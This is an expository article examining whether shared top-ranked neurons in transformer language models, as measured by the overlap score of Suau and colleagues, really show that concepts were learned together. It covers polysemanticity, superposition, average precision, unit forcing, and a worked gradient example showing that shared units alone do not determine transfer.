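# Shared units and concept co-learning in neural networks, and what they imply for polysemanticity

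## Neurons, concepts and polysemanticity

Concept co-learning is the idea that a neural network which uses the same units for two concepts has learned those concepts together. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) proposed it for language models. They searched trained models for the units that best detect a given concept, found that related concepts shared many of these units, and took the overlap as evidence of co-learning. This inference is open to dispute, because units respond to several things at once for various reasons, some of which have little to do with when the network learned what. In a separate line of research, on what individual units respond to, a unit is called polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things.

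### Units, training and concepts

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on every token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, write the standard MLP as

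W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the token's vector, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate by itself. The original transformer used ReLU for σ, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

A unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of a layer's output. Its activation on a token is a single number. For example, a unit in the middle of the MLP might have weights (2, −1) and constant −1. On a token with the vector (3, 1), it computes 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so its activation is 4. On a token with the vector (1, 3), it computes 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. Suau and colleagues count the outputs of the linear layers in both the attention part and the MLP as units, which gives 414,720 units for GPT2-Large, which has 36 blocks.

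Training sets the weights by gradient steps. The model makes predictions on some text, and a loss function measures the error. The training program calculates how fast the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a weight leading out of a unit, the size of the move is proportional to the unit's activation, so a token doesn't change that weight if the unit's activation is zero. If two concepts activate the same unit, training on text containing either one therefore adjusts the same outgoing weights. This is the basic reason for connecting shared units with learning. The finished model shows only the end state, so researchers use checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training, to follow when a unit begins to respond to a concept.

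Suau and colleagues define a concept in a way that a program can apply, using two sets of 100 to 1,000 sentences each. Positive sentences contain the concept and negative sentences do not. Their collection has 1,641 concepts, built from the word senses in the lexical database WordNet. For 1,344 of them, the positive sentences contain a word in one sense (say, "chair" as a piece of furniture) and the negative sentences lack the word. For the other 297, the negative sentences contain the same word in a different sense, such as "chair" for a professorship. A unit gets one score per sentence, which is its highest activation on any token. A good detector scores high on the positive sentences and low on the negative ones.

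This approach is practical but rather limited. If the negative sentences don't contain the word "chair", a unit that only responds to its spelling can be mistaken for a detector of furniture. A unit may also detect a concept without the network using that unit to process it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept: it must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering it must change how the concept figures in the network's predictions. Ranking units by how well they detect a concept tests only the first condition. Suau and colleagues tested the second for a few concepts by forcing groups of top-ranked units in GPT2-Large to be active. With 60 or 80 units for "bird" forced on, the model began to write about sparrows and wings. These results show the effect of groups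 of units, but the role of any single unit remains unclear.

### Four notions that are easy to confuse

A unit can respond to several concepts because they all fall under one broader concept. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog heads facing either left or right. Earlier layers handle the two orientations separately, and a later layer combines them. Similarly, a language-model unit that is active on sentences about chairs and tables may simply be a furniture unit.

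A polysemantic unit responds to unrelated concepts. Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues examined synthetic images optimized to activate this unit. The images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle property common to cats and cars. A monosemantic unit responds to a single feature, meaning one property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each unit. A direction is a fixed set of proportions between the units' activations, such as "unit 1 up by two, unit 2 down by one."

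A distributed representation spreads one concept over many units. Suppose three units represent "chimpanzee" with the pattern (1, 1, 0), "gorilla" with (1, 0, 1) and "onion" with (0, 1, 1). Each unit is active for two of the three concepts, so one active unit isn't enough to identify the concept, but the whole pattern is. There are as many units as concepts, so a shortage of units did not force the sharing.

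Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. With two units, only two feature directions can be at right angles to each other. Three features can still fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but then they interfere: when one feature is present at strength 1, a measurement along each of the other two directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements when features are sparse, meaning rarely present, and that ReLU filters out part of the interference. The paper's formal criterion is that superposition holds if WᵀW has no inverse, where the columns of W are the feature directions. This is always the case when there are more columns than dimensions. Superposition also forces features to share units, since if three features each activate at least one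 of two units, at least two of the features must activate the same unit.

### Sharing without any shortage of space

The converse does not hold, as an example with two features in a layer of two units shows. The units are A and B, and the features are "plural" and "past tense". If plural has the direction (1, 0) and past tense has (0, 1), unit A responds only to plurals and unit B only to the past tense.

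If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, plural becomes (0.71, 0.71) and past tense becomes (−0.71, 0.71). A plural word now raises both units by 0.71, and a past-tense word lowers A and raises B by the same amount, so both units respond to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, so the next layer can read off the plural without interference from past tense by multiplying each activation by 0.71 and adding the results. A plural word gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and a past-tense word gives −0.5 + 0.5 = 0.

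Elhage and colleagues point out that if you multiply a layer's output by any invertible matrix M, and the weights that read this output by the inverse of M, the network computes exactly what it did before, but in different coordinates. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give an example in which the concepts "noun", "singular" and "animal" each start on their own axis and end up as mixtures of all three axes. The argument applies in full to the residual stream, the running vector that transformer blocks read from and add to, so its individual coordinates have no special status.

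The argument fails inside an MLP because σ sits between M and its inverse. ReLU would cut the −0.71 in the example to zero, so the turned network would no longer behave like the original. Elhage and colleagues call the basis in such a layer privileged: the architecture treats the unit axes differently from other directions, which somewhat encourages features to line up with them but does not guarantee it. For example, the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) involve only positive activations, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and a later layer can still separate the two features exactly because it has two equations for two unknowns. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) likewise notes that a network may use combinations of units even where the basis is privileged. Barez and colleagues warn that finding polysemantic units does not by itself establish superposition.

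This matters for any argument from shared units, because the tidy network has no units that respond to both plural and past tense and the turned one has two, although the two networks can have identical outputs. Data from Suau and colleagues provide weak evidence of the same effect. In GPT2-Large, they found very good single-unit detectors for more than ten times as many concepts in the layer whose outputs go straight into σ as in the layers that write to the residual stream. This is roughly what one would expect if features line up with units only where the basis is privileged. However, the layer feeding σ is also four times as wide, so some of the gap may arise because it has more candidate units.

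### Where the terms come from

Researchers argued for sharing units long before the discovery of polysemantic ones. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) compared the distributed scheme with a "local" one, which uses one unit for each entity, and favored the distributed scheme partly for its efficiency. If n units each respond to a zone of radius r in a k-dimensional space, and the zones overlap, the accuracy with which the active units together locate a point is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹. In six dimensions, doubling the radius therefore makes the code 32 times more accurate. This advantage holds only if few points need to be represented at the same time.

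The other part concerned learning, and the co-learning idea comes from it. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". If "gorilla" has a similar pattern over the same units, its effects change too, and the network now treats gorillas as more likely to like onions. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further changes undo the effect on the units that all apes share, leaving the fact stored in the connections from the units that distinguish chimpanzees. Learning would not spread this way between orthogonal patterns. Hinton and colleagues thought the spread was usually helpful, but called it interference when it occurred between unrelated items.

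In these examples, someone had to choose the patterns. Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, also from 1986, showed that a network trained on propositions can learn suitable patterns by itself, with units that explicitly represent information that is only implicit in the propositions.

Decades later, researchers found single units in large trained networks that responded to different kinds of image, though nobody had designed them to. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, clustered the images that most activated a given unit and generated one synthetic image per cluster. The output unit for "grocery store" responded both to rows of produce and to a shop front seen from the car park. The paper calls such units multifaceted. Hidden units were harder to interpret. One seemed to blend a scuba diver with a turtle, and the 15 images that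 activated it most also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested "something underwater" as a description. Even with two further visualization methods, they could not determine whether the unit truly combined different things or their clusters had mixed different kinds of image.

Olah and colleagues drew a firmer distinction in 2020. Their glossary defines a multifaceted feature as one that responds to several cases, and a polysemantic feature as the special case where these are unrelated. They also showed how a network can mix unrelated features. InceptionV1 has a dedicated unit that detects cars from wheels below and windows above, but the next layer spreads the car signal across a number of units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and suggested that it saves units and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

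Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, equate polysemanticity with what neuroscientists had already observed in brains and called mixed selectivity. They also describe a unit in the language model GPT2-Medium that reacts strongly to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to prepositions such as "of" and "by". Such units do not seem to be rare. According to the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per unit in a small language model.

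People still have to judge how unrelated the concepts are. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite units that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, which have no obvious connection. Another responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Clocks and locks both have round, numbered dials, so a person might well count them as one concept and the birds as a separate, unrelated one.

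In the study by Suau and colleagues, chairs and tables share many top-ranked units. They resemble the apes in Hinton's example, where similar things have similar patterns, so what a network learns about one could easily carry over to the other. But cat faces and car fronts also share a unit, and so do plural and past tense in a network whose axes have merely been rotated. These cases raise the question of whether shared units show that a network learned two concepts together.

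## How overlap between concepts is measured, and what the first study found

Suau and colleagues thought that shared units show this, at least for concepts with related meanings. The claim was a side result of their 2020 study. They mainly wanted to find units that detect concepts in trained transformers, compare models by how many concepts they detect well, and steer a model's writing by forcing such units to be active. Earlier work on image networks had found that a single filter can represent several concepts, so they looked for concepts that shared many of their best detectors.

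### From sentences to a ranking of units

The study uses 1,641 concepts, of which 1,344 are word senses and 297 are contrasts between two senses of the same word. All the sentences for these concepts come from OneSec, a dataset that labels one word in each sentence with its WordNet sense. Suau and colleagues describe these annotations as weak and warn that they contain inconsistencies.

For each sentence, the method keeps only a unit's highest activation, a step known as max-pooling. A longer sentence has more chances to produce a high value, so Suau and colleagues are only partly right that this step makes the method invariant to length. If a unit passes some level on a random 1% of tokens, it will pass that level at least once in about 10% of ten-token sentences and 33% of forty-token sentences. If the positive sentences for two unrelated concepts are both long, the units most sensitive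 to length will move up the ranking for both. The study reports no check for this.

The program then scores each unit as a detector of each concept. It sorts the concept's sentences by the unit's pooled activation, highest first. At each positive sentence, it calculates the precision, the share of positive sentences in the list up to and including that one. The mean of these precisions is the average precision (AP), a standard way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve. For example, if sorting by a unit's activation puts three positive and three negative sentences in the order positive, positive, negative, positive, negative, negative, the three precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, so the unit's AP is 0.92. A perfect detector puts all the positive sentences first and has an AP of 1.

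A unit that responds at random has an AP close to the share of positive sentences, so the chance level varies between concepts. It is 0.5 with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative sentences, but about 0.09 with 100 positive and 1,000 negative sentences. In GPT2-Large, the best of the 414,720 units has an AP of only 0.294 for a contrast between two senses of "surprise", so positive sentences can hardly make up more than about 29% of that set. An AP of 0.5, which is the chance level in a balanced set, would be well above chance there.

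AP also depends on the direction of the response. If the unit in the example gave its lowest values to the three positive sentences, it would separate the two groups perfectly, yet its AP would be (1/4 + 2/5 + 3/6)/3 = 0.38. Past-tense words lowered unit A's value in the rotated network described earlier, and AP would rank a unit like that low even though it carries information about the past tense.

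### The overlap score

For RoBERTa-Large, a transformer that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides of them, this procedure gives about 363 million AP values, one for each pair of a unit and a concept. To compare concepts, Suau and colleagues reduced these values to yes or no. A unit belongs to a concept's top set if its AP for that concept is higher than that of 99% of the model's units. The overlap score of two concepts q and v with the top sets S_q and S_v is

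Ω(q, v) = |S_q ∩ S_v| / |S_q ∪ S_v|

or the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. This quantity is also known as the Jaccard similarity. It is 0 if the sets have no unit in common and 1 if they are identical.

RoBERTa-Large has 221,184 units, so each top set contains about 2,212 of them. If two sets share m units, their score is m/(4,424 − m). The score of 0.458 for "chair" (the furniture) and "table" therefore means they share about 1,390 units, or 63% of each set. In general, a score of Ω corresponds to a shared fraction of 2Ω/(1 + Ω), which is higher than Ω unless Ω is 0 or 1.

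Suau and colleagues published the five highest-scoring partners for each of eight word senses, all in RoBERTa-Large:

| Word sense | Partners with the highest overlap scores |
|---|---|
| chair (furniture) | table 0.458; bed 0.361; cup 0.341; contrast of table (furniture) with table (of data) 0.336; floor 0.328 |
| chair (professorship) | contrast with chair (furniture) 0.575; fellow 0.371; director 0.297; administration 0.243; member 0.241 |
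| suspension (interruption) | contrast with suspension (mixture) 0.522; recovery 0.398; season 0.396; prospect 0.387; attempt 0.380 |
| suspension (mixture) | solution 0.492; deposit 0.438; material 0.432; powder 0.415; crystal 0.413 |
| phone (device) | subscriber 0.423; talk 0.344; contrast of two senses of need 0.328; user 0.321; message 0.320 |
| phone (speech sound) | contrast with phone (device) 0.412; letter 0.362; contrast of American (language) with American (person) 0.335; word 0.330; form 0.297 |
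| market (commercial activity) | economy 0.388; market (customers) 0.353; capital 0.349; labor 0.304; wealth 0.267 |
| market (customers) | market (commercial activity) 0.353; industry 0.221; banking 0.211; contrast with market (commercial activity) 0.208; leader 0.198 |

The concepts that overlap most with a word sense mostly fit its meaning. The furniture sense of "chair" overlaps with tables and beds, and the professorship sense with fellows and directors. The two closely related senses of "market" overlap strongly with each other. Suau and colleagues concluded that concepts with related senses have a high overlap of top units, "evidencing concept co-learning". They also suggested that if a dialogue system keeps failing on a group of sentences and nobody knows what those sentences have in common, the known concepts that overlap most with the group might explain it.

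These lists are good evidence that top sets carry information about a sentence's topic. Each word sense had 1,640 possible partners, so if the scores were noise, the five partners picked for "chair" would not include a table, a bed and a floor.

Spelling can't explain all of the overlap either. The word "chair" appears in the positive sentences for both its furniture sense and its professorship sense. But the score is symmetric and the furniture sense is not among the five best partners of the professorship sense, so the two overlap by at most 0.241, the score of the fifth partner. In the contrast between the two kinds of table, the positive and negative sentences all contain the word "table", so a unit can't get a high AP by responding to that word alone. Yet half of this contrast's top set is also in the top set for chairs.

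A score of 0.241 still means that 39% of each set is shared, and many of those shared units could respond to the word "chair" in any sense. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) found that a shared word form raises overlap more than a shared meaning does.

The match between "fellow" and professorships is also weaker than it seems, because the listed sense of "fellow" is "a friend who is frequently in the company of another". A fellow of a college would make much more sense. Given the weak annotations, OneSec may well have put academic fellows under the wrong definition. If so, the top sets reflect the sentences correctly, but the WordNet label is wrong.

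### How much overlap unrelated concepts would have

The simplest baseline for judging a score assumes that the two top sets are independent random draws from the whole model. Each unit then has a 1% chance of being in each set and a 0.01% chance of being in both. The expected number of shared units is 221,184 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 22, which gives a score of 22/4,402, or 0.005. The number of shared units would rarely fall outside 13 to 31. All the published scores are at least 39 times the chance level.

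Assuming independence is too generous, though, because some units may be better at telling sentences apart whatever the concept. Suppose each concept's top set is drawn at random from a limited pool of such units. If a top set takes up a fraction p of the pool, the expected score is roughly p/(2 − p). With the whole model as the pool, p is 0.01 and the formula gives 0.005 again. With a pool of 10% of the units, p is 0.1 and the score rises to 0.053, about ten times higher, even though the concepts are unrelated.

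In RoBERTa-Large, Suau and colleagues found most of the good detectors in two of the four types of linear layer, the one at the start of the attention part and the one at the start of the MLP. These two types hold seven-ninths of all units, so a preference for them would raise the chance level only from 0.005 to about 0.0065. Concentration alone could produce a score of 0.33 only if the good detectors came from a pool of at most 4,424 units, or 2% of the model. Such extreme concentration seems unlikely to fully explain the overlap of chairs and tables.

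The scores of unrelated pairs could settle this, but the study doesn't report them. Its eight lists cover 39 of about 1.35 million concept pairs, all chosen because their scores are the highest for that word sense. Suau and colleagues also published two-dimensional maps made with t-SNE, a method designed to place concepts with similar top sets near each other. The maps show which concepts are neighbors, but not how far the scores fall for a pair such as "chair" and "market".

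A few of the published pairs suggest that the typical score may be far above 0.005. The list for "phone" includes the contrast between two senses of "need" (something necessary that is lacking, and a condition requiring relief). This contrast has no obvious connection to telephones, but it scores 0.328, the same as "floor" does for the furniture sense of "chair". "Suspension", in the sense of an interruption, scores 0.380 with "attempt", almost as high as the 0.388 for "market" and "economy". Perhaps the sentences for "suspension" and "attempt" come from similar texts, such as sports reports. Shared contexts of this kind make the scale hard to interpret. If loosely related pairs often score around 0.35, then 0.458 is only a modest increase.

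The scale also differs from one word sense to another. The fifth-best partner for "suspension" as a mixture is "crystal", with a score of 0.413. No partner for "market" in the sense of customers scores that high, not even the other sense of "market". So no single threshold for high overlap works for every word sense.

### Top sets are mostly not expert units

Suau and colleagues call a unit an "expert unit" for a concept if it classifies that concept with at least a given AP, and they vary the threshold by purpose. At a threshold of 0.95, the median word sense had 7 expert units in RoBERTa-Large, and most word senses had fewer than 50. The top set always has about 2,212 units, so for the median word sense, over 99% of the top set falls below 0.95.

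Some of these other units may still be decent detectors, since an AP of 0.93 is fairly good. The study doesn't report the AP at the edge of the top set, so we can't tell how weak the weakest members are. But the overlap score would barely change whether two concepts shared all their experts or none. If the seven best units for "chair" are all among the 1,390 that it shares with "table", the score is 0.458. If seven other units replaced them in the set for "table", with none of the replacements shared, the score would be 0.455.

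The best detectors matter much more in another part of the same study, where Suau and colleagues counted a concept as acquired if at least one unit passed a threshold. They chose the thresholds at which the share of acquired concepts best matched the models' results on standard language tests. These were very high, 0.997 for word senses and 0.985 for contrasts. The squared correlation with test results then averaged 0.833, but each calculation used at most five models, and the thresholds had been chosen to maximize this correlation. At these thresholds, RoBERTa-Large had acquired 197 of the 1,344 word senses and 15 of the 297 contrasts.

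The overlap score has no such requirement. In the study's list of the best AP for each concept in GPT2-Large, "chair" as furniture (0.9935) and "table" (0.9744) both fall below the threshold for acquisition. Both values indicate excellent detectors, so the failure to pass reflects the strictness of the threshold more than gaps in the model's knowledge. Still, a model can count as having co-learned two concepts without counting as having acquired either.

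The contrast between the two senses of "market" is a more serious case because, as Suau and colleagues note, its best AP is only 0.523. If positive and negative sentences were equally common, this would be hardly better than chance, and the best of more than 200,000 units should score somewhat above chance by luck alone. If positive sentences were rarer, the best unit would be a weak detector but not a useless one. Either way, no single unit reliably tells the two senses apart. Selecting a fixed 1% of units still gives a top set of 2,212. This set has an overlap score of 0.208 with the set for the customer sense of "market", or about 760 shared units, while independent sets would share about 22.

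A concept without a good detector can still overlap heavily with another one when both are measured on the same positive sentences. The contrast and the word sense share their positive sentences and differ only in their negative ones. If many of the sentences about customers happened to mention advertising, units that respond to advertising would rise in both rankings. The two top sets would then overlap even if none of those units detected the customer sense of "market".

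The highest score in the table, 0.575, has the same problem. It is the overlap between the professorship sense of "chair" and the contrast between that sense and the furniture sense. Suau and colleagues call this high overlap interesting. But the positive sentences for both are about professorships, so the score doesn't show whether the model learned two different concepts together. It is closer to a test of how much the top set depends on the choice of negative sentences.

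Read that way, the result is rather worrying, because changing only the negative sentences replaces 27% of the top set for the professorship sense of "chair", 31% for "suspension" as an interruption, 42% for "phone" as a speech sound and 66% for "market" as customers. Some change is expected, since units that respond to the word itself should drop out when both groups of sentences contain it. But a "concept" in this method is always a comparison between two groups of sentences, so two overlap scores are comparable only if the negative sentences were chosen in the same way.

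New sentences of the same kind make less difference. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, repeatedly drew different sentences for the same concepts and found that the resulting sets of expert units in GPT-2 had an overlap of around 0.8. They selected units by fixed AP cut-offs instead of taking the top 1%, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that overlap scores have a practical ceiling well below 1, and that the 0.458 for chairs and tables is closer to that ceiling than it looks.

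### Forcing top units to be active

For the forcing experiment, Suau and colleagues used GPT2-Large, which generates text one token at a time. RoBERTa-Large was not built to do this.

They set each selected unit to the median value that it has when the concept is present in the input, and kept it there while the model continued the words "Once upon a time". The reasoning behind this starts from a formula for text x that contains a concept c:

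p(x | c) ∝ p(c | x) · p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the model would write text x anyway, and p(c | x) is the probability that x contains concept c. The formula gives a high probability to text that is both plausible and about c. Suau and colleagues assumed that the top units already play the role of p(c | x) inside the model, so forcing more of them would strengthen this factor. If too many were forced, this factor would outweigh p(x), and the text would stop making sense.

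The results for "bird" follow this pattern. With no units forced, the model wrote about a friend who used to teach high school English. Forcing 40 units had no visible effect, and the model wrote about treasures and a horse. The sparrows mentioned earlier appeared with 60 units and the wings with 80. With 200 units, the text became incoherent and ended by repeating the word "bird". The method could also separate two senses of one word. Units for "lead" as a position in a race produced a podium, and units for "lead" as a metal produced nickel, zinc and copper.

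Forcing units worked less well for one sense of "work". The best unit for that sense has an AP of only 0.851, compared with 0.9995 for "bird". With 40 units forced, the model wrote about an ancient palace and a madman's museum, and with 100 it mostly repeated "WORK". This fits the idea that a concept needs good detectors before forcing can steer the text towards it, but all of this rests on a small number of sample texts.

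The experiment shows that top-ranked units influence the text, but it is much weaker evidence about overlap. A top set in GPT2-Large contains about 4,147 units. The 60 units that made the sparrows appear are the top 1.4% of that set, and the 200 that ruined the text are the top 4.8%. The overlap score counts every unit in the top set equally, so it depends almost entirely on units that the experiment did not change. The overlap scores also come from a different model, RoBERTa-Large.

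Suau and colleagues also did not force the units that two concepts share to be active. One could force some of the units shared by "chair" and "table", then compare the text with what the model writes when the same number of units found only in the set for "chair" are forced. If the shared units led to text about furniture in general, this would suggest that they represent the broader category. If they led to chairs in some contexts and tables in others, they would look more like parts of two separate representations. Fedzechkina and colleagues considered forcing shared units but decided against it, because the outcome depends heavily on how many units one chooses and they had no clear prediction to test. Even a clear result would only describe the finished model. Suau and colleagues used only models that were already trained, so they did not observe any concept being learned in the 2020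 study.

### What became of the claim

The same three researchers returned to expert units in *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2021), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022. This follow-up keeps the AP ranking and the forcing of units but drops the 297 contrasts, the overlap score and the term "co-learning". It doesn't retract the earlier claim or explain its absence. It is about controlling what a model writes, especially making "he" and "she" equally likely after a phrase such as "The nurse said that", which doesn't require measuring the overlap between concepts.

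The follow-up tests the ranking more carefully. Suau and colleagues forced the 30 highest-ranked units for "man" and measured the probability that the model would continue "The nurse said that" with "he". They did the same with units 31 to 60, 61 to 90 and so on, and with ten random groups of 30. For "woman", they measured the probability of "she" after "The doctor said that". The top 30 had the strongest effect for both concepts, and the effect tended to weaken further down the ranking. But it rose again at units 121 to 150 for "man" and at units 91 to 120 for "woman". Suau and colleagues suggested that the ranking may place some good units too low, or that units may have to be considered jointly instead of one at a time.

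The second possibility also affects the overlap score. AP treats every unit as a separate detector, and the score counts the units that two lists share. If concepts depend on combinations of units, as in the distributed patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas, two concepts can use the same units in different combinations. The score would then be high even though the model keeps the two concepts distinct.

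Suau and colleagues also found that they could induce a concept with its expert units, but setting those units to zero did not effectively remove the concept from the text. Other units may carry the same information, in which case the top expert units are only part of what the model has learned about a concept. Zero may also have been a poor choice of value, because a unit's activation may be far from zero even when the concept is absent.

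Fedzechkina and colleagues later applied the overlap score to checkpoints. They replaced the top 1% with fixed AP cut-offs between 0.5 and 0.9, which prevents a concept without good detectors from getting a full-sized top set. At strict cut-offs, however, small models have so few expert units that many pairs of concepts share none. The researchers also compared related concepts with randomly regrouped ones, which supplies the kind of baseline missing in 2020. A revised version of their work, *ExpertLens*, appeared in a journal in 2026.

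## What "co-learning" can mean, and the argument from shared units

Suau and colleagues define co-learning only through the overlap score that measures it. They write that similar concepts are "co-learnt by a certain number of experts", which may only mean that the same units detect both concepts. It could also mean that the network learned the two concepts in the same period, or that learning one affected how well it could detect the other.

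### Three meanings that come apart

In its weakest sense, co-learning means that the finished network represents both concepts with some of the same units. This can be tested on a single finished model. If the units are shared, disabling them should worsen the model's predictions about both concepts more than disabling the same number of other units would.

Joint acquisition means the network learned both concepts in the same period of training. Performance on both should then start to rise, and level off, at about the same checkpoints. Equally common concepts may show the same pattern even if they are unrelated, so a fair test compares related pairs with unrelated pairs of the same frequency.

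Transfer means that training on one concept improves performance on the other, and interference means that it worsens performance. Testing for either requires an experiment. Researchers can make two copies of a checkpoint, train one on text about chairs and the other on unrelated text for the same number of steps, and then test both copies on text about tables.

Each of these can occur without the other two. A network might learn about chairs, then never see a chair again and learn about prime numbers. Some units that respond to chairs may also be useful for primes, so the two concepts would have a shared representation even though the network learned them at different times. Training on primes may still leave its knowledge of chairs intact if the effects on the shared units cancel out.

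Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) describe a case of joint acquisition alone in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. In their small networks, all tasks share one encoder, the part that compresses the input, but each task has its own linear readout and depends on different features of the input. They proved that the best encoder with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency times the feature's strength within the task. They expect training to add features in order of utility, highest first. A feature of strength 0.3 in a task that makes up 20% of the data has a utility of 0.06, and so does a feature of strength 0.6 in a task that makes up 10%. A network with room for both should therefore learn these two unrelated features at about the same time. The loss depends only on which features the encoder keeps, so giving each feature its own unit works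 as well as mixing them.

Interference between two concepts can also occur when no hidden unit responds to both. Suppose the last layer of a language model adds a separate constant to each word's score. Training on sentences about chairs raises the constant for "chair". The probabilities of all words must sum to 1, so "onion" becomes slightly less likely everywhere, including in recipes the model had already learned.

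Suau and colleagues measured something close to shared representation, which is all they need to suggest that known concepts can help explain an unknown group of sentences. But showing that a model's knowledge of chairs carries over to tables would require evidence of transfer, and showing that it learned both at the same time would require evidence of joint acquisition.

### The argument, premise by premise

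The inference from overlap to co-learning is easier to judge if we write out its steps:

1. The top-ranked units for a concept represent that concept.
2. Units in the top sets of two concepts therefore represent both.
3. They represent both because training on the two concepts shaped them together.

If all of this is true, the argument goes, overlap measures co-learning.

The forcing experiments with birds and metals support the claim that top-ranked units represent the concept, but only for the highest ranks. The claim would be false if the units merely detected something that often accompanies the concept, such as long sentences or the vocabulary of sports reports. It would also be false if the rest of the network did not use these units, or if the network represented the concept only through combinations of units. Suau and colleagues raise this last possibility for contrasts between two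 senses of a word, but say they have not explored it. One could test the claim by altering units from every part of the top set and checking whether the model's predictions about the concept change.

The step from one concept to two depends on what "represent" means. A unit that represents only the broader category of furniture can have a high AP for both chairs and tables. Testing the unit on sentences about wardrobes and shelves would help distinguish the two cases, because a furniture unit should respond to them and a unit that represents chairs and tables specifically should not. A defender of the argument could reply that a furniture unit is the best example of co-learning, because sentences about chairs and sentences about tables both taught the network the category. This may well be right, but it is a claim about how training shaped the unit, and AP provides no evidence for it.

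That causal claim is the hardest to establish. It would be false if the unit already responded to both concepts at initialization, when the weights were still random, or if training on chairs shaped the unit and the network later used it for tables without changing it. A third kind of text, such as descriptions of rooms, could also have produced a unit that responds to both. Researchers could test the claim by training two networks from the same initial weights on the same data, except that sentences about tables are removed for one of them. If the units for chairs are the same in both networks and respond to tables, then training on tables did not shape them.

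Even if training did shape the shared units together, overlap measures co-learning only if the two increase and decrease together. If co-learning means transfer, a larger overlap should go with a larger benefit. That isn't necessarily the case, and a network with four hidden units shows why.

### From shared units to transfer

Take a network with one hidden layer and two outputs, one for concept A and one for concept B. Hidden unit i has the incoming weights wᵢ, and its activation on the input x is ReLU(wᵢ · x). The dot stands for the dot product: multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. Each concept has its own readout weights, aᵢ for A and bᵢ for B, on the same hidden units:

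f_A(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x)

f_B(x) = Σᵢ bᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x)

A training example for A consists of an input x_A and a target y_A. The error is e_A = f_A(x_A) − y_A and the loss is ½e_A². The loss changes with the output at the rate e_A, and the output changes with the activation of unit i at the rate aᵢ. If the unit is active, its activation changes with wᵢ at the rate x_A. If it is inactive, small changes to wᵢ have no effect. A gradient step with learning rate η therefore changes the incoming weights of each active unit by

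Δwᵢ = −η e_A aᵢ x_A

Now give the network an input x_B that belongs to concept B. For a unit that is active on both inputs, the step has changed the activation by Δwᵢ · x_B, and B's readout multiplies this change by bᵢ. Adding up these units gives

Δf_B(x_B) = −η e_A (x_A · x_B) Σ aᵢbᵢ

where the sum runs only over units active on both inputs. The result is exact as long as the step doesn't switch any unit on or off for x_B. Training on A also changes A's readout weights, but B's output doesn't depend on them.

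For example, let x_A = (1, 1, 0) and x_B = (1, 0, 1), so that x_A · x_B = 1. All four hidden units have the incoming weights (1, 1, 1), which gives each an activation of 2 on both inputs. A's readout weights are all +1. Both outputs are 1 below their targets, so both errors are −1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Only B's readout weights vary:

| B's readout weights | Sum of aᵢbᵢ | Change in B's output | B's loss before and after |
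|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | +4 | +0.4 | 0.50 → 0.18 |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| −1, −1, −1, −1 | −4 | −0.4 | 0.50 → 0.98 |

The same step on A helps B in one network, does nothing in another and harms B in the last. The three networks have identical hidden layers, so each unit has the same activation on every possible input, and the AP values, top sets and overlap scores are the same too. No score based only on these activations could distinguish the three cases, because the difference is in the weights after the hidden layer.

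The harmful case can arise because a language model has to predict words. If the output only had to report whether B was present, a unit that is highly active on sentences about B would probably count in favor of B. But when the model predicts words, a unit that responds to both cats and cars may raise the probability of "purred" and lower that of "parked", while other units make up for the damage in sentences about cars.

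If no unit is active on both inputs, the sum is empty and B's output stays the same. So in this network, sharing units is necessary for transfer but not sufficient. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) similarly describes weight sharing as raising the potential for both transfer and interference.

The sum and the overlap score also don't cover quite the same units. A unit that is active on every sentence can contribute to the sum even if its AP is no better than chance for either concept.

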